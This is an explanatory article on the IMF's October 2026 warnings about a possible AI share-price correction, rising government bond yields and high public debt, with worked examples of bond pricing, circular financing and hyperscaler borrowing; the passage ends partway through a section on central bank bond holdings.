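# The IMF's October 2026 warning on AI share prices, government bond yields and public debt

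## What the IMF warned of in October 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has some 190 member countries, monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble. Its staff published two reports in Bangkok on 13 October 2026, during its annual meetings with the World Bank. In one, they slightly raised their forecast for world growth in 2026. In the other, they warned that a fall in AI-related share prices and a further rise in government bond yields could each unsettle financial markets while high public debt leaves governments less able to respond.

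### The two reports

The growth forecast appeared in the World Economic Outlook (WEO), the IMF's twice-yearly report of growth and inflation forecasts. The October edition, titled "Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices", centers on a baseline, a set of figures for each economy that follows from stated assumptions. In the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), IMF staff assumed, for example, that oil would cost an average of $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027, and that governments would keep to their established policies.

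The IMF gave its warning about markets in the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), its twice-yearly assessment of risks in the world's financial markets and institutions. It released this edition, "Resilience, Risk, and Transformation", in stages. The release schedule for the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) lists a chapter on hedge funds for 6 October and one on tokenization, the recording of financial assets as digital tokens, for 8 October. The opening chapter, "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities", was published with the full report on 13 October.

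The two reports differ in method as well as subject. The WEO estimates the most likely path of the economy, then discusses what could push it off course. The GFSR starts from weaknesses in the financial system and examines how a shock would act on them. In the foreword to the April 2026 GFSR, the IMF called this a "vulnerability-based framework" and argued that recent market performance is a poor guide on its own, because borrowing, mismatches between assets and debts, and links between institutions can all make a shock worse. The IMF could therefore raise a growth forecast and issue a financial warning on the same morning without contradicting itself.

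Both are staff reports. The IMF's Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, discussed the WEO on 28 September and commented on it, but its views are the staff's and not necessarily those of the directors or their governments. The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) has the same disclaimer. The warning therefore came from the IMF's economists, and it does not commit the United States, China or any other member to their diagnosis.

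### The setting

*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026, Reuters) reports that IMF staff forecast global growth of 3.1% in 2026, up from the 3.0% they had expected in July, and 3.4% in 2027. Growth in 2025 was 3.5%. War in the Middle East had kept oil above $100 a barrel, but strong investment in AI infrastructure was offsetting the damage, most of all in countries that build AI platforms or supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. Growth was narrowly based, with 32 countries accounting for 95% of it, compared with 54 in April (Associated Press, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The forecasts assume that tankers will again be carrying oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz by March and that demand for AI will grow more slowly. The baseline therefore already includes some cooling of the AI industry,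 and the warning in the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR) concerns a sharper cooling. Financial conditions, meaning how easily and at what cost companies and governments can raise money, were still loose.

### The warning itself

IMF staff named three risks that could each trigger turmoil and a sudden tightening of financial conditions in the near term: an AI correction, a sharper rise in sovereign bond yields, and cyberattacks. An AI correction is a sharp fall in the prices of shares and other assets tied to the AI industry. A sovereign bond yield is the annual return an investor gets from buying a government bond at today's price. The staff chose the three risks by how likely each was to cause a shock and how severely that shock could hit markets, according to 后 (2026), *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, an account of the IMF's report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

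IMF staff noted that the core AI companies had been profitable up to then, which eased the pressure on their share valuations. But Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, the IMF's own summary of the GFSR, wrote that a correction could follow if investment and profits weakened or proved less durable than investors expected. Borrowing, concentrated holdings and circular financing could deepen the fall. In circular financing, an AI supplier funds a customer that commits to buy the supplier's products. IMF staff found 14 such transactions since 2023.

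The staff wrote that renewed inflation or worry about public finances could send government bond yields up sharply and spread turmoil to other markets. Trading conditions were stable overall, and hedge funds had unwound some of their borrowed positions without incident. But public debt was still high, and so was rollover risk, the risk that a government can replace maturing debt only at much higher cost, or not at all. The staff judged that this made a disorderly rise in yields more likely.

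The IMF also warned of cyberattacks, which could disrupt payments, trading or access to deposits. Links between financial firms could spread the disruption.

None of these events would necessarily threaten financial stability by itself, but each could become systemic if weaknesses elsewhere amplified it. A systemic event damages the financial system's ability to move money and provide credit. For example, a 20% fall in AI shares would make well-funded investors poorer, but it could do far more harm if investors had borrowed to buy the shares and had to sell other assets to repay their lenders.

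Some coverage overlooked this condition. World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) said the IMF took another financial crisis as given, though it also quoted the clause that makes systemic trouble depend on "underlying vulnerabilities". Randall (2026), writing for American investment advisers in *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks*, said the report contained one of the IMF's starkest warnings about sovereign bonds in years. That describes the tone fairly, but the warning is not a forecast, since the published accounts give no date or probability for a fall in AI shares or a jump in yields.

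Public debt is part of the IMF's argument about yields rather than a fourth risk on its list. The IMF refers to debt sustainability, which is a government's ability to keep servicing its debt without default, very high inflation or implausibly large budget cuts. Doubts about debt sustainability raise yields, because lenders who worry about a government's finances want a better return for holding its bonds. Higher yields then weaken debt sustainability by making new borrowing more expensive. Vamvakidis and Wu wrote of a growing risk of "adverse feedback loops" involving budget imbalances and leveraged bond trades. The IMF lists putting debt on a sustainable path first among its policy priorities.

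Debt also limits what governments can do about the other shocks. Vamvakidis and Wu write that policymakers have much less room than in the past to support the economy, with debt high, inflation returning and borrowing costs up. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, made the same point in a speech to the assembled governors on 16 October. She compared the world economy to a boat in heavy waves whose ability to maneuver is "impaired by a heavy load of public debt", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom at Bangkok* (2026). Two days earlier, in a notice for the Fiscal Monitor, its report on public finances, the IMF had said that debt was increasing, interest rates were higher and spending pressures were persistent across countries.

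The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) had listed both market risks a year earlier: stretched asset valuations and growing pressure in sovereign bond markets.

### Bonds, yields and other basic terms

Governments borrow by selling bonds. A typical bond pays a fixed sum every year, the coupon, and returns the amount borrowed, the principal, on a set date. Investors trade bonds among themselves, and a bond's price changes from day to day while its payments stay the same. A buyer who pays a lower price therefore earns a higher return, or yield, which is why prices and yields move in opposite directions.

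Take a ten-year bond with a principal of $100 that pays $4 a year. When investors want a return of 4%, the bond sells for exactly $100. Suppose the yield on new ten-year bonds then rises to 5%. Nobody will pay $100 for $4 a year when $100 now buys $5 a year, so the price of the old bond has to fall until it too returns 5%. To find that price, an investor converts each future payment into its value today:

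price = 4/1.05 + 4/1.05² + … + 4/1.05¹⁰ + 100/1.05¹⁰

The ten coupons are together worth about $30.89 today and the principal about $61.39, for a total of about $92.28. The holder has lost about 7.7% of the bond's price, although the government has not missed a payment and the yield has moved by only one percentage point. If the yield had instead fallen to 3%, the price would have risen to about $108.53.

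The same rise in yield from 4% to 5% lowers the price of a two-year bond by about 1.9% and that of a thirty-year bond by about 15.4%, because the holder of the longer bond receives the low coupon for many more years. Because of this risk, investors usually want extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. This extra yield is called the term premium. If investors expect short-term interest rates to average 3.5% over ten years and the ten-year bond yields 4.2%, the term premium is 0.7 percentage points.

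The 5% in the formula is a discount rate, the rate used to convert future income into its value today. Investors value shares in a similar way, except that a company's future profits are uncertain and have no end date. To set the discount rate for other assets, investors usually start with government bond yields and add an amount for risk.

When yields rise, a government pays the higher rate on new borrowing, including what it borrows to replace maturing bonds. Payments on its existing bonds don't rise immediately because their coupons are usually fixed. How much a government needs to borrow depends partly on its primary balance, which is revenue minus spending other than interest. A government with a primary deficit has to borrow even before it pays interest. Fiscal buffers are the room a government has to borrow or spend in a crisis without alarming its lenders.

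Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, magnifies gains and losses. An investor who puts up $20, borrows $80 and buys $100 of the ten-year bonds described above loses $7.70 when yields rise to 5%. That is 7.7% of the bonds' value but almost 39% of the investor's own money. Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for large investors, often borrow this way through repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. If the bonds lose value, the lender can ask for more security or decline to renew the loan, and the fund may have to sell.

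Nonbanks are financial institutions other than banks, such as hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. The largest AI borrowers include the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud computing data centers. Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields* reports that the hyperscalers' share of the world's new investment-grade corporate bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) rose from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%. AI companies and governments now seek money from many of the same investors.

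### How the risks connect

Higher government bond yields can push down share prices, including those of AI companies, because they raise the discount rate that investors apply to future profits. They also weaken public finances, since governments must pay the higher rate on new bonds sold to cover deficits or replace old debt. A correction in AI share prices can reduce tax revenue by lowering profits, capital gains and economic growth. Banks and nonbanks hold the bonds, own or finance the shares, and lend to the companies, so losses on any of these can reduce their capital and willingness to lend.

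## How an AI correction could start and spread

An AI correction would begin with a change in investors' expectations. A share's price reflects the profits investors expect the company to earn over many years, so it can fall sharply while the company is still making money. IMF staff describe a sequence in which AI investment or profits disappoint, investors cut their earnings forecasts, and share prices fall.

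A standard formula shows why a small disappointment can matter so much. If a company pays out all its profit, and investors expect that profit to grow at a steady rate forever, then:

value = next year's profit / (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose a company will earn $10 billion next year, investors use a discount rate of 8%, and they expect growth of 5% a year. The company is worth $10 billion / (0.08 − 0.05), or about $333 billion. If investors come to expect growth of 4%, its value falls by a quarter to $10 billion / (0.08 − 0.04), or $250 billion, although next year's profit is the same. For a company with expected growth of 2%, the same one-point downgrade would cut the value by only about 14%. Shares in fast-growing industries are therefore more sensitive to cuts in expected growth.

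### What could set it off

The most direct trigger is weak sales or earnings at the companies that develop AI models. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) wrote that big disappointments of this kind could undermine expectations and lower share prices. She also mentioned unsettling incidents involving the most advanced models, and cyberattacks, either of which could damage confidence without bad news about profits.

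Overbuilding is another possible trigger. The IMF pointed to growing evidence that AI could succeed without investment on the hyperscalers' current scale, and that its economic benefits could fall short of hopes, according to *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), an article from the Chinese newspaper Guoji Jinrong Bao. Cheaper AI would help the businesses that use it, but hyperscalers' spending is income for chip makers, builders and power companies, and investors have bid up many of those companies' shares on the assumption that the spending will continue.

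The IMF's April 2026 GFSR describes how a slowdown would reach these suppliers. It cited projections of $3.4 trillion in AI-related capital spending by 2029, 70% of it by hyperscalers. If hyperscalers held back, because of the war in the Middle East or for another reason, construction firms, power producers, chip designers and data center operators could all lose revenue at about the same time. A slowdown would also affect the wider economy. *Progress and peril*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, credited the hyperscalers with driving a surge in US spending on chips, data centers and power that helped growth exceed expectations.

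### From AI shares to other markets

The first losses might stay within the technology industry, according to Athanasios Vamvakidis, deputy director of the IMF's monetary and capital markets department. He said at the press briefing on 13 October that investors had priced different industries separately and that shares outside AI had performed unevenly during the year, so their prices did not obviously depend on the AI boom. 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济，宏观政策“救市”空间严重受限*, reports that he was more worried about what would follow those losses.

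He argued that AI shares support the economy because people who own them feel richer and spend more, and because AI companies invest heavily. If both kinds of spending fell, businesses with no connection to AI would sell less, and their shares would fall too. Investors were also unusually willing to take risks. If they became more cautious, they would sell other risky assets and charge companies more to borrow, which would slow the economy further.

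The US stock market is concentrated in a few companies, so an initial fall in their shares would have a larger effect on the whole market. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla make up more than 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from 12% a decade ago. Their combined market value has risen by more than half in two years. If their shares fell by 20% and the other companies' shares did not move, the index would fall by about 7%, compared with 2.4% at their old weight. Anyone who saves through a fund that tracks the index therefore has a large stake in these seven companies, although they are not equally dependent on AI.

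Borrowing makes the later stages of a correction more severe. Guoji Jinrong Bao reports that the IMF pointed to growing debts among AI companies, hedge funds that invest in them, and individuals who borrow to buy AI shares. Forced sales by the hedge funds and individuals would push prices down further.

Shares in the largest AI companies also tend to rise and fall together. For the April 2026 GFSR, IMF staff modeled the daily returns of seven companies at the center of the industry's deals: Alphabet, AMD, Amazon, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They first removed the part of each return that the wider market could explain. From early September to the end of December 2025, the average cumulative return on the seven shares rose by about 12 percentage points, and the staff attributed 7 of those points to the shares reinforcing one another. When they simulated an even closer connection,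 returns were higher in good times, but the companies were more exposed to deep falls after bad news. The estimate covers only four months. Shares in one industry also move together partly because the same news affects them all, so the estimate is better evidence that the seven would fall together than that their deals would cause the fall.

Foreign investors would share the losses. Vamvakidis said that the rest of the world's exposure to US assets, and to AI assets in particular, was the highest on record. The IMF expects the worst falls in Asia's advanced stock markets, which respond most strongly to movements in AI shares. Markets in the euro area, the United Kingdom and most emerging economies respond less, and the response weakened in most places during 2026. But 葛 notes that investors in these markets greatly increased their holdings of the big US AI companies between 2022 and 2026.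 A British pension saver could therefore lose money in an AI correction even if British shares did not fall.

### How circular financing works

In the AI industry's circular deals, suppliers finance a few large customers that depend on the same boom they do. Suppliers in other industries also commonly finance their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars, but a carmaker has many thousands of borrowers, most of whom earn their wages in other industries.

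Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for 10% of an AI developer, which values the developer at $100 billion. A lender lends the developer another $20 billion. In return for the chip maker's investment, the developer signs a contract to buy $10 billion of its chips a year for four years.

In the first year, the developer pays for its chips with the chip maker's own $10 billion. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and three more years of orders, and its share price rises. The developer will use the lender's money to buy chips in the second and third years, but it needs paying customers to cover its wages, electricity and interest, and to buy the chips in the fourth year.

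Now suppose the developer planned to earn $12 billion from customers in the second year and earns only $6 billion. It can no longer afford the contract, and persuades the chip maker to halve the remaining orders from $20 billion to $10 billion. Investors now value the developer at $50 billion, so the chip maker's stake falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. The lender begins to doubt that the developer can repay, and could sell the loan for only $15 billion. The chips that secure the loan also lose value, because other developers are buying fewer of them. The lender refuses to provide more money, and the developer cuts its orders again.

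An ordinary supplier would have lost only the orders, but the chip maker has also lost half its investment, at the same time and for the same reason. IMF staff call this "wrong-way risk", a banking term for an exposure that gets worse as the other party becomes less able to pay. Jason Wu, an IMF assistant director, called it a "triple whammy" at a press briefing, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

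In many of the real deals, the supplier is a hyperscaler that invests in a company building advanced models, and that company buys data center capacity from the hyperscaler. 余 (2026), a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains in the commentary *关注全球金融风险新变化，加强国际合作防风险* that the investment gives the AI company money to buy computing power, and the purchase contract then helps it borrow because lenders treat the contract as a sign of creditworthiness. Because contracts throughout the industry depend on similar expectations for AI sales, one disappointment can reduce a company's value, its ability to repay and its demand for computing power at the same time.

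In April, IMF staff also warned that companies in these circles might report inflated revenue that bears little relation to outside demand. They said the deals were raising valuations, citing sharp increases in the market value of listed companies that announced deals with OpenAI and other unlisted AI companies. Those increases could have another explanation, since a large order from a healthy customer ought to raise a supplier's share price. The price movement alone doesn't show whether the customer will be able to pay.

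### The 14 deals

IMF staff reviewed 14 publicly disclosed circular deals for the October GFSR. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In exchange, they secured commitments for $1.4 trillion in future revenue from chip orders or purchases of services. Stan adds that the companies receiving the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and promised revenue.

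The promised revenue therefore depends on the success of a few companies with weak finances. Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that stress at these companies would lower revenue forecasts and the value of the investments, which would weaken the debt built up in the deals. Investors expect almost $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of equity and debt, and most of it will have to come from customers outside the circle.

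The totals, however, are a poor guide to how much anyone could lose, because they don't show how much of the $950 billion investors have already paid and how much they have only promised. Contracts of this kind often release money in stages, such as when a data center opens or a customer reaches a sales target. Some also let one side delay or withdraw, and a commitment is much weaker if the buyer can cancel it at little cost.

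A commitment of $1.4 trillion means $280 billion a year over five years, or $140 billion a year over ten. Adding the three totals together could count the same dollar twice, once as an investment and again as revenue, because some of the equity and debt will pay for the promised purchases. The review covers only deals that companies disclosed, so it may leave out private arrangements.

IMF staff became more concerned about circular financing during 2026. In April they wrote that its effect on financial stability "appears modest currently", but in October they warned that such deals could deepen an AI correction.

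### From profits to borrowing

Hyperscalers paid for the first part of the AI boom mostly out of their own profits. The usual measure of their ability to do this is free cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. A company that brings in $100 billion and spends $60 billion on data centers has $40 billion left for shareholders or savings. If it raises that spending to $120 billion, it has to find $20 billion elsewhere.

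In April 2026, IMF staff reported that earnings at the major hyperscalers had grown as fast as capital spending, and that free cash flow was still high. The companies had raised more than $100 billion in bonds since January 2025, mainly for future spending. The staff described the companies' credit quality as strong and demand for their bonds as very healthy. Six months later, according to Stan, the IMF found that free cash flow was falling fast and that hyperscalers increasingly needed debt.

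Hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide had reached 10% by mid-October 2026 and was still growing, Georgieva wrote. The figure covers only new bonds, so their share of all outstanding bonds is likely to be smaller. The share of new bonds has risen tenfold in two years, so bond funds that once held almost no AI debt are now buying a good deal of it.

Forecasters expected some of this. The April GFSR includes estimates that the investment bank Morgan Stanley made in July 2025 of how the industry would pay for $2.9 trillion of data centers through 2028:

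| Source of money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash flow | 1,400 |
| Private lending | 800 |
| Private equity, venture capital, governments' funds and other capital | 350 |
| Corporate bonds and other corporate debt | 200 |
| Bonds backed by data center income or property loans | 150 |

On these estimates, the industry would have to raise about half the money from sources other than the hyperscalers' own cash flow. The forecast for corporate debt now looks low. By April 2026 hyperscalers had already sold bonds worth more than half the amount expected through 2028, though not necessarily all for data centers. IMF staff noted that hyperscalers had since announced higher spending, so the total cost may also be meaningfully larger.

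Lending to data centers carries its own risks. They often depend on one or two hyperscalers as tenants, and in some places developers wait two to seven years for a connection to the power grid. A developer who borrows for a few years to build a data center usually expects to replace that loan with a longer one when the building opens. If AI spending has fallen by then, the developer faces the same rollover risk as an indebted government.

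Debt also limits how a company can respond to bad news. A hyperscaler that pays for data centers from its profits can stop building and keep the cash, which hurts its suppliers but not its own solvency. If it borrows to build them, it owes interest whether or not customers use them. The October GFSR identifies neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI, as possible weak links because they are more indebted and less profitable than hyperscalers.

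### Equipment that becomes obsolete early

How much hyperscalers will need to borrow depends partly on how long their equipment lasts. Companies depreciate equipment, meaning they spread its cost over its expected life instead of deducting it all from profit in the year they buy it. The April 2026 GFSR calculated from the accounts of ten hyperscalers, seven American and three Chinese, that they assumed an average life of about seven years for their buildings and equipment. But the advanced chips that account for much of the cost of AI computing could become obsolete within two years.

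The staff then asked what would happen if the average life were three years. The hyperscalers' buildings and equipment are worth about $46 for every $100 of annual sales. Spread evenly, that is a cost of about $6.60 a year over seven years, or about $15.30 a year over three. Profit before interest and tax would fall by almost $9 for every $100 of sales. In the IMF's more detailed calculation, the profit margin falls by just over 9 percentage points. In a harsher version, where buildings and equipment are worth a full year's revenue, depreciation would equal a third of sales and the companies' combined profit would disappear.

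Companies would also have to replace the equipment sooner. If they borrowed all the extra money needed, their debt would rise from about $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. Using a model that compares the value of a company's assets with what it owes, the staff estimated that the cost of insuring the hyperscalers' debt against default would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. That cost ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points at the time.

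That would be a large change in how lenders see these companies, but it falls well short of a crisis. If the hyperscalers paid an extra 0.6 percentage points on $1 trillion of debt, their annual interest bill would rise by $6 billion, which is small compared with their investment plans. IMF staff described early obsolescence as essentially a business risk, not an imminent threat to financial stability. The scenario is severe in one way, because it applies a three-year life to everything that hyperscalers own, including buildings that should last for decades. Older chips may also remain useful for less demanding work. But the scenario leaves out any fall in AI sales, which could easily happen at the same time.

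### The case against alarm

The IMF accepts the strongest argument against a crash, that the core AI companies make money. Their profits have grown along with their share prices, so investors are paying for actual earnings as well as hopes. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* assumes that the core includes chip makers such as Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix, and reports that customers have reserved most of such companies' production for years ahead. A chip maker with that many advance orders could lose some customers and still sell everything it makes.

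Households are also financially stronger than they were before some earlier crises. The IMF found that their debt burdens have fallen in recent years while their net worth has risen, which makes them an unlikely source of systemic trouble. A fall in share prices could still reduce their spending, and low-income households could suffer disproportionately.

High share prices may also turn out to be justified. Georgieva wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, and AI companies could collect part of the extra income. But if competition forces those companies to cut their prices, most of the benefit could go to customers instead of investors.

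The core companies' profits also depend partly on the AI investment they appear to justify. When a hyperscaler buys $70 billion of chips and spreads the cost over seven years, the chip maker records $70 billion of revenue as it delivers them, but the hyperscaler records a cost of only $10 billion a year. The industry's combined profits therefore look high while it is building quickly, and would come under pressure if building slowed. Some of the chip makers' customers are also paying with money from suppliers and lenders. Current profits make an immediate collapse less likely, but they don't show whether the final users of AI will eventually pay enough to cover the investment.

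### Comparison with 2000

The usual comparison is with the boom in internet shares that ended in March 2000. Over the next two and a half years the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value. Many of the internet companies had never made a profit, and in this respect today's leading AI companies are much stronger.

However, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026) reports that the US stock market's total value equaled 226% of the country's annual output, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% fall in US share prices would now wipe out wealth equal to about 45% of a year's output, compared with about 26% in 2001. A smaller correction could therefore reduce consumer spending as much as a larger one did then.

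The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. US shares had already fallen a long way from their peak by 2001, so the ratio at the height of the internet boom was higher than 132%. Large US companies also earn much of their profit abroad, so US output alone is an imperfect benchmark for their value.

The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reports that the IMF found greater concentration risk in the S&P 500 in October 2025 than during the internet boom. The IMF also judged that share prices had risen faster than expected earnings since that spring. Its models supported its October warning about stretched valuations. A year later, its staff still described an AI correction as a possibility. Measures of concentration and valuation help show how far prices could fall, but they have been of little use in predicting when.

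The IMF pointed out in January that many critical AI companies were not listed on any stock exchange, and that their borrowing could have consequences not seen in the internet era. Traders revalue listed companies every day, but an unlisted company may keep the valuation from its last fundraising round for months, so its investors and lenders can discover large losses late and all at once.

### Share prices and borrowing since October 2026

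AI shares were sensitive to bad news on the day of the IMF's warning. Semiconductor shares fell on 13 October after the head of Broadcom, a US chip company, compared many AI investors to gamblers in a casino. According to Guoji Jinrong Bao, South Korean technology companies were also hurt by reports that the Chinese memory chip maker CXMT was making good progress with a new chip design, which raised the prospect of tougher competition. No major AI company had announced poor results in either case.

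A drop of this kind is much smaller than the correction in the IMF's warning. On 8 November, 余 still described global financial markets as resilient overall and an AI correction as a potential risk. Concern at the IMF continued, and *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (Jeffery, 2026), an interview published on 26 November, reports that Adrian, an IMF adviser, saw leverage and vulnerabilities linked to AI among the threats to the financial system's resilience, alongside strained public finances.

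## Why government bond yields rose and what could push them higher

The IMF warned in October 2026 that government bond yields could jump again. Between February and September, the average ten-year yield in the Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies had risen by more than one percentage point to its highest level in nearly two decades, according to *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026), an article on the IMF's website.

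### The two parts of a yield

A ten-year bond has to pay roughly what investors expect to earn by lending for one year, ten times in a row, plus the term premium:

long-term yield = average short-term rate expected over the bond's life + term premium

In symbols, the yield on a bond with n years left is approximately:

y(n) = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)] / n + TP(n)

Here r(1) is today's one-year interest rate, r(2) is the one-year rate that investors expect a year from now, and so on up to the bond's last year. TP(n) is the term premium. Short-term rates closely follow the central bank's policy rate, so the average in the formula is mostly a forecast of that rate.

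Suppose investors expect one-year rates to stay at 3% indefinitely and want a term premium of 0.8 percentage points on a ten-year bond. The bond then yields 3.8%. After an oil shock, they expect the central bank to hold rates at 4.5% for three years before returning to 3%. The average expected rate over ten years rises to 3.45%, and the ten-year yield rises to 4.25%. The two-year yield rises by the full 1.5 points, but the thirty-year yield rises by only 0.15 points, because three years of high rates make little difference to a thirty-year average. If the thirty-year yield rises by a whole point, investors must either expect high rates to last much longer or want a larger term premium.

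Nobody can observe the term premium directly. Economists estimate expected short-term rates from surveys or statistical models and treat the rest of the yield as the premium, so an error in the estimated rates causes an error in the premium. On 27 November 2026, the US ten-year bond yielded 4.92%. The term premium was about 0.2 points if investors expected short-term rates to average 4.7% over the decade, but about 0.9 points if they expected an average of 4%.

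### How high yields went

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched their first strikes. Bond yields rose sharply within weeks and again from August. On 18 August, long-term borrowing costs in the United States, Japan and Germany reached their highest levels in decades, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bond markets from U.S. to Japan whacked* (2026). That week the US ten-year yield passed 4.7% and the thirty-year yield passed 5.3%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026).

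The US Treasury responded by announcing that it would buy back more of its own bonds, and long-term yields fell briefly. Buybacks add a buyer to the market, but they don't reduce the government's debt if it borrows again to pay for them. By 29 September the thirty-year yield had risen above 5.61%, its highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). Two days later the ten-year yield also reached its highest level since 2002, according to The Irish Times' *Global bond sell-off pushes 10-year Treasury yield to highest since 2002* (2026). A new thirty-year bond bought at a yield of 5.3% in August had lost about 4.5% of its price by the end of September, which is most of a year's interest.

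Yields have eased since then in most large markets:

| Ten-year bond | Earlier yield | Latest yield |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.00% (late October) | 4.92% (27 November) |
| France | 5.02% (late October) | 4.45% (8 December) |
| United Kingdom | 5.20% (27 November) | 5.13% (8 December) |
| Germany | 3.28% (27 November) | 3.18% (8 December) |

The October figures come from Yardeni (2026), in the investor newsletter *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*, and the November figures from Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). The 8 December figures come from *欧债收益率集体下跌，英国10年期国债收益率跌1.7个基点* (2026), an item in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Japanese yields also fell in the week the US yield slipped to 5.00%.

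### Dearer energy and higher policy rates

Expensive oil and gas raise consumer prices directly, through fuel and heating bills, and indirectly, through the cost of making and moving goods. If a central bank fears that the increase will spread to wages and other prices, it raises its policy rate or postpones a cut.

Investors anticipated this within a month of the first strikes. In April 2026, IMF staff reported that investors in several advanced and emerging economies had raised the inflation rate they expected over the next two years by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The staff inferred this from inflation swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the actual inflation rate. In some countries, investors had switched from expecting cuts in policy rates to expecting increases.

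Further bad news kept those expectations high. By the start of September, new fighting in the Gulf had pushed oil prices up again, and the chair of the US Federal Reserve had hinted at tighter policy (Chivers, 2026, *Global bond yields hit highest levels in decades*). In late November, investors expected both the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank to raise rates in December, according to Morningstar. The US two-year yield, which depends mainly on the next few policy decisions, was then 4.69%, only about a quarter of a percentage point below the ten-year yield.

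The AI boom has also given central banks a reason to keep rates up. The Star's *IMF chief urges action on rising fiscal risks* (2026) reports that in August, Georgieva described a "tug of war" between the damage to supply from the Middle East and the extra demand from AI. The two pull economic growth in opposite directions, but both can raise inflation, because lost oil supply makes goods scarcer and spending on data centers increases competition for workers, materials and power.

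### Deficits, debt and the term premium

In the October GFSR, IMF staff attributed the rise in ten-year yields since the war began to investors expecting higher short-term rates and wanting a larger term premium. The GFSR reports that term premiums had reached the upper end of their historical range, especially in advanced economies. The staff saw renewed worry about lasting deficits and high public debt as the clearest reason, along with the larger supply of bonds that deficits bring.

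A government with a deficit has to sell more bonds than it repays. Investors who already own as many long bonds as they want will buy more only at a higher yield. They may also worry that a heavily indebted government will eventually press its central bank to keep rates low and let inflation reduce the real value of the debt. That risk matters far more to the owner of a thirty-year bond than to someone whose bond matures next year.

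The IMF's April evidence is consistent with this. Advanced economies with more government debt held outside their central banks had higher term premiums and forward yields. A forward yield is the rate that today's bond prices imply for a later period. For example, if a five-year bond yields 4.5% and a ten-year bond yields 5%, investors are in effect accepting 5.5% for the second five years. Forward yields are useful here because an oil shock that lasts two or three years should barely affect them. Dabla-Norris and Valdes add that long-term forward rates in the United States have become more sensitive to projected government debt in recent years.

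A comparison between countries cannot prove that debt causes the difference. IMF staff noted that forward yields and term premiums also vary with expected central bank policy, uncertainty about inflation, and the cost of protecting foreign investments against currency movements. The change within the United States is better evidence, because many national characteristics stayed the same while investors became more sensitive to debt.

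Investors also have reason to want a larger premium because government bonds now offer less of the protection against falling share prices that once made low yields acceptable. In an ordinary recession, demand and inflation fall, the central bank cuts rates, and bonds gain value while shares lose it. But when energy becomes scarce, inflation rises while the economy weakens, so bonds and shares can fall together. Both fell in the United States, the euro area, Japan and the United Kingdom after the war began, and IMF staff wrote that more frequent supply shocks had weakened the protection bonds used to offer.

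IMF staff also pointed to competition from AI companies' bonds, though Randall writes that this doesn't appear to be the main cause. The staff thought larger term premiums might have spread from advanced economies to emerging ones.

News reports are a poor guide to how much each cause contributed. Reuters published articles about the August sell-off on consecutive days, with different emphases. The first, on BNN Bloomberg's site, led with renewed inflation worries. The second, Gulf Times' *Global bond markets put governments on notice over fiscal, inflation risks* (2026), led with "ballooning government debt" and geopolitics. A longer war can raise both expected inflation and government spending, so their effects are hard to separate, even in careful studies.

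### Fewer steady buyers

For more than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, central banks were among the largest buyers of government bonds. They bought bonds to lower long-term interest rates and support the economy, a policy called quantitative easing, and did so even when prices were high. Since inflation returned in the early 2020s, several have shrunk their holdings, mostly by not replacing bonds that mature.

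This increases the amount of government bonds that other investors must hold. Suppose a government needs to borrow $500 billion to cover its deficit while its central bank lets $200 billion of the government's bonds mature without replacing them. The government has to sell new bonds to repay the central bank as well, so other investors must buy $700 billion of bonds. If the central bank had instead bought an additional $200 billion of bonds, other investors would have needed to buy only $300 billion.

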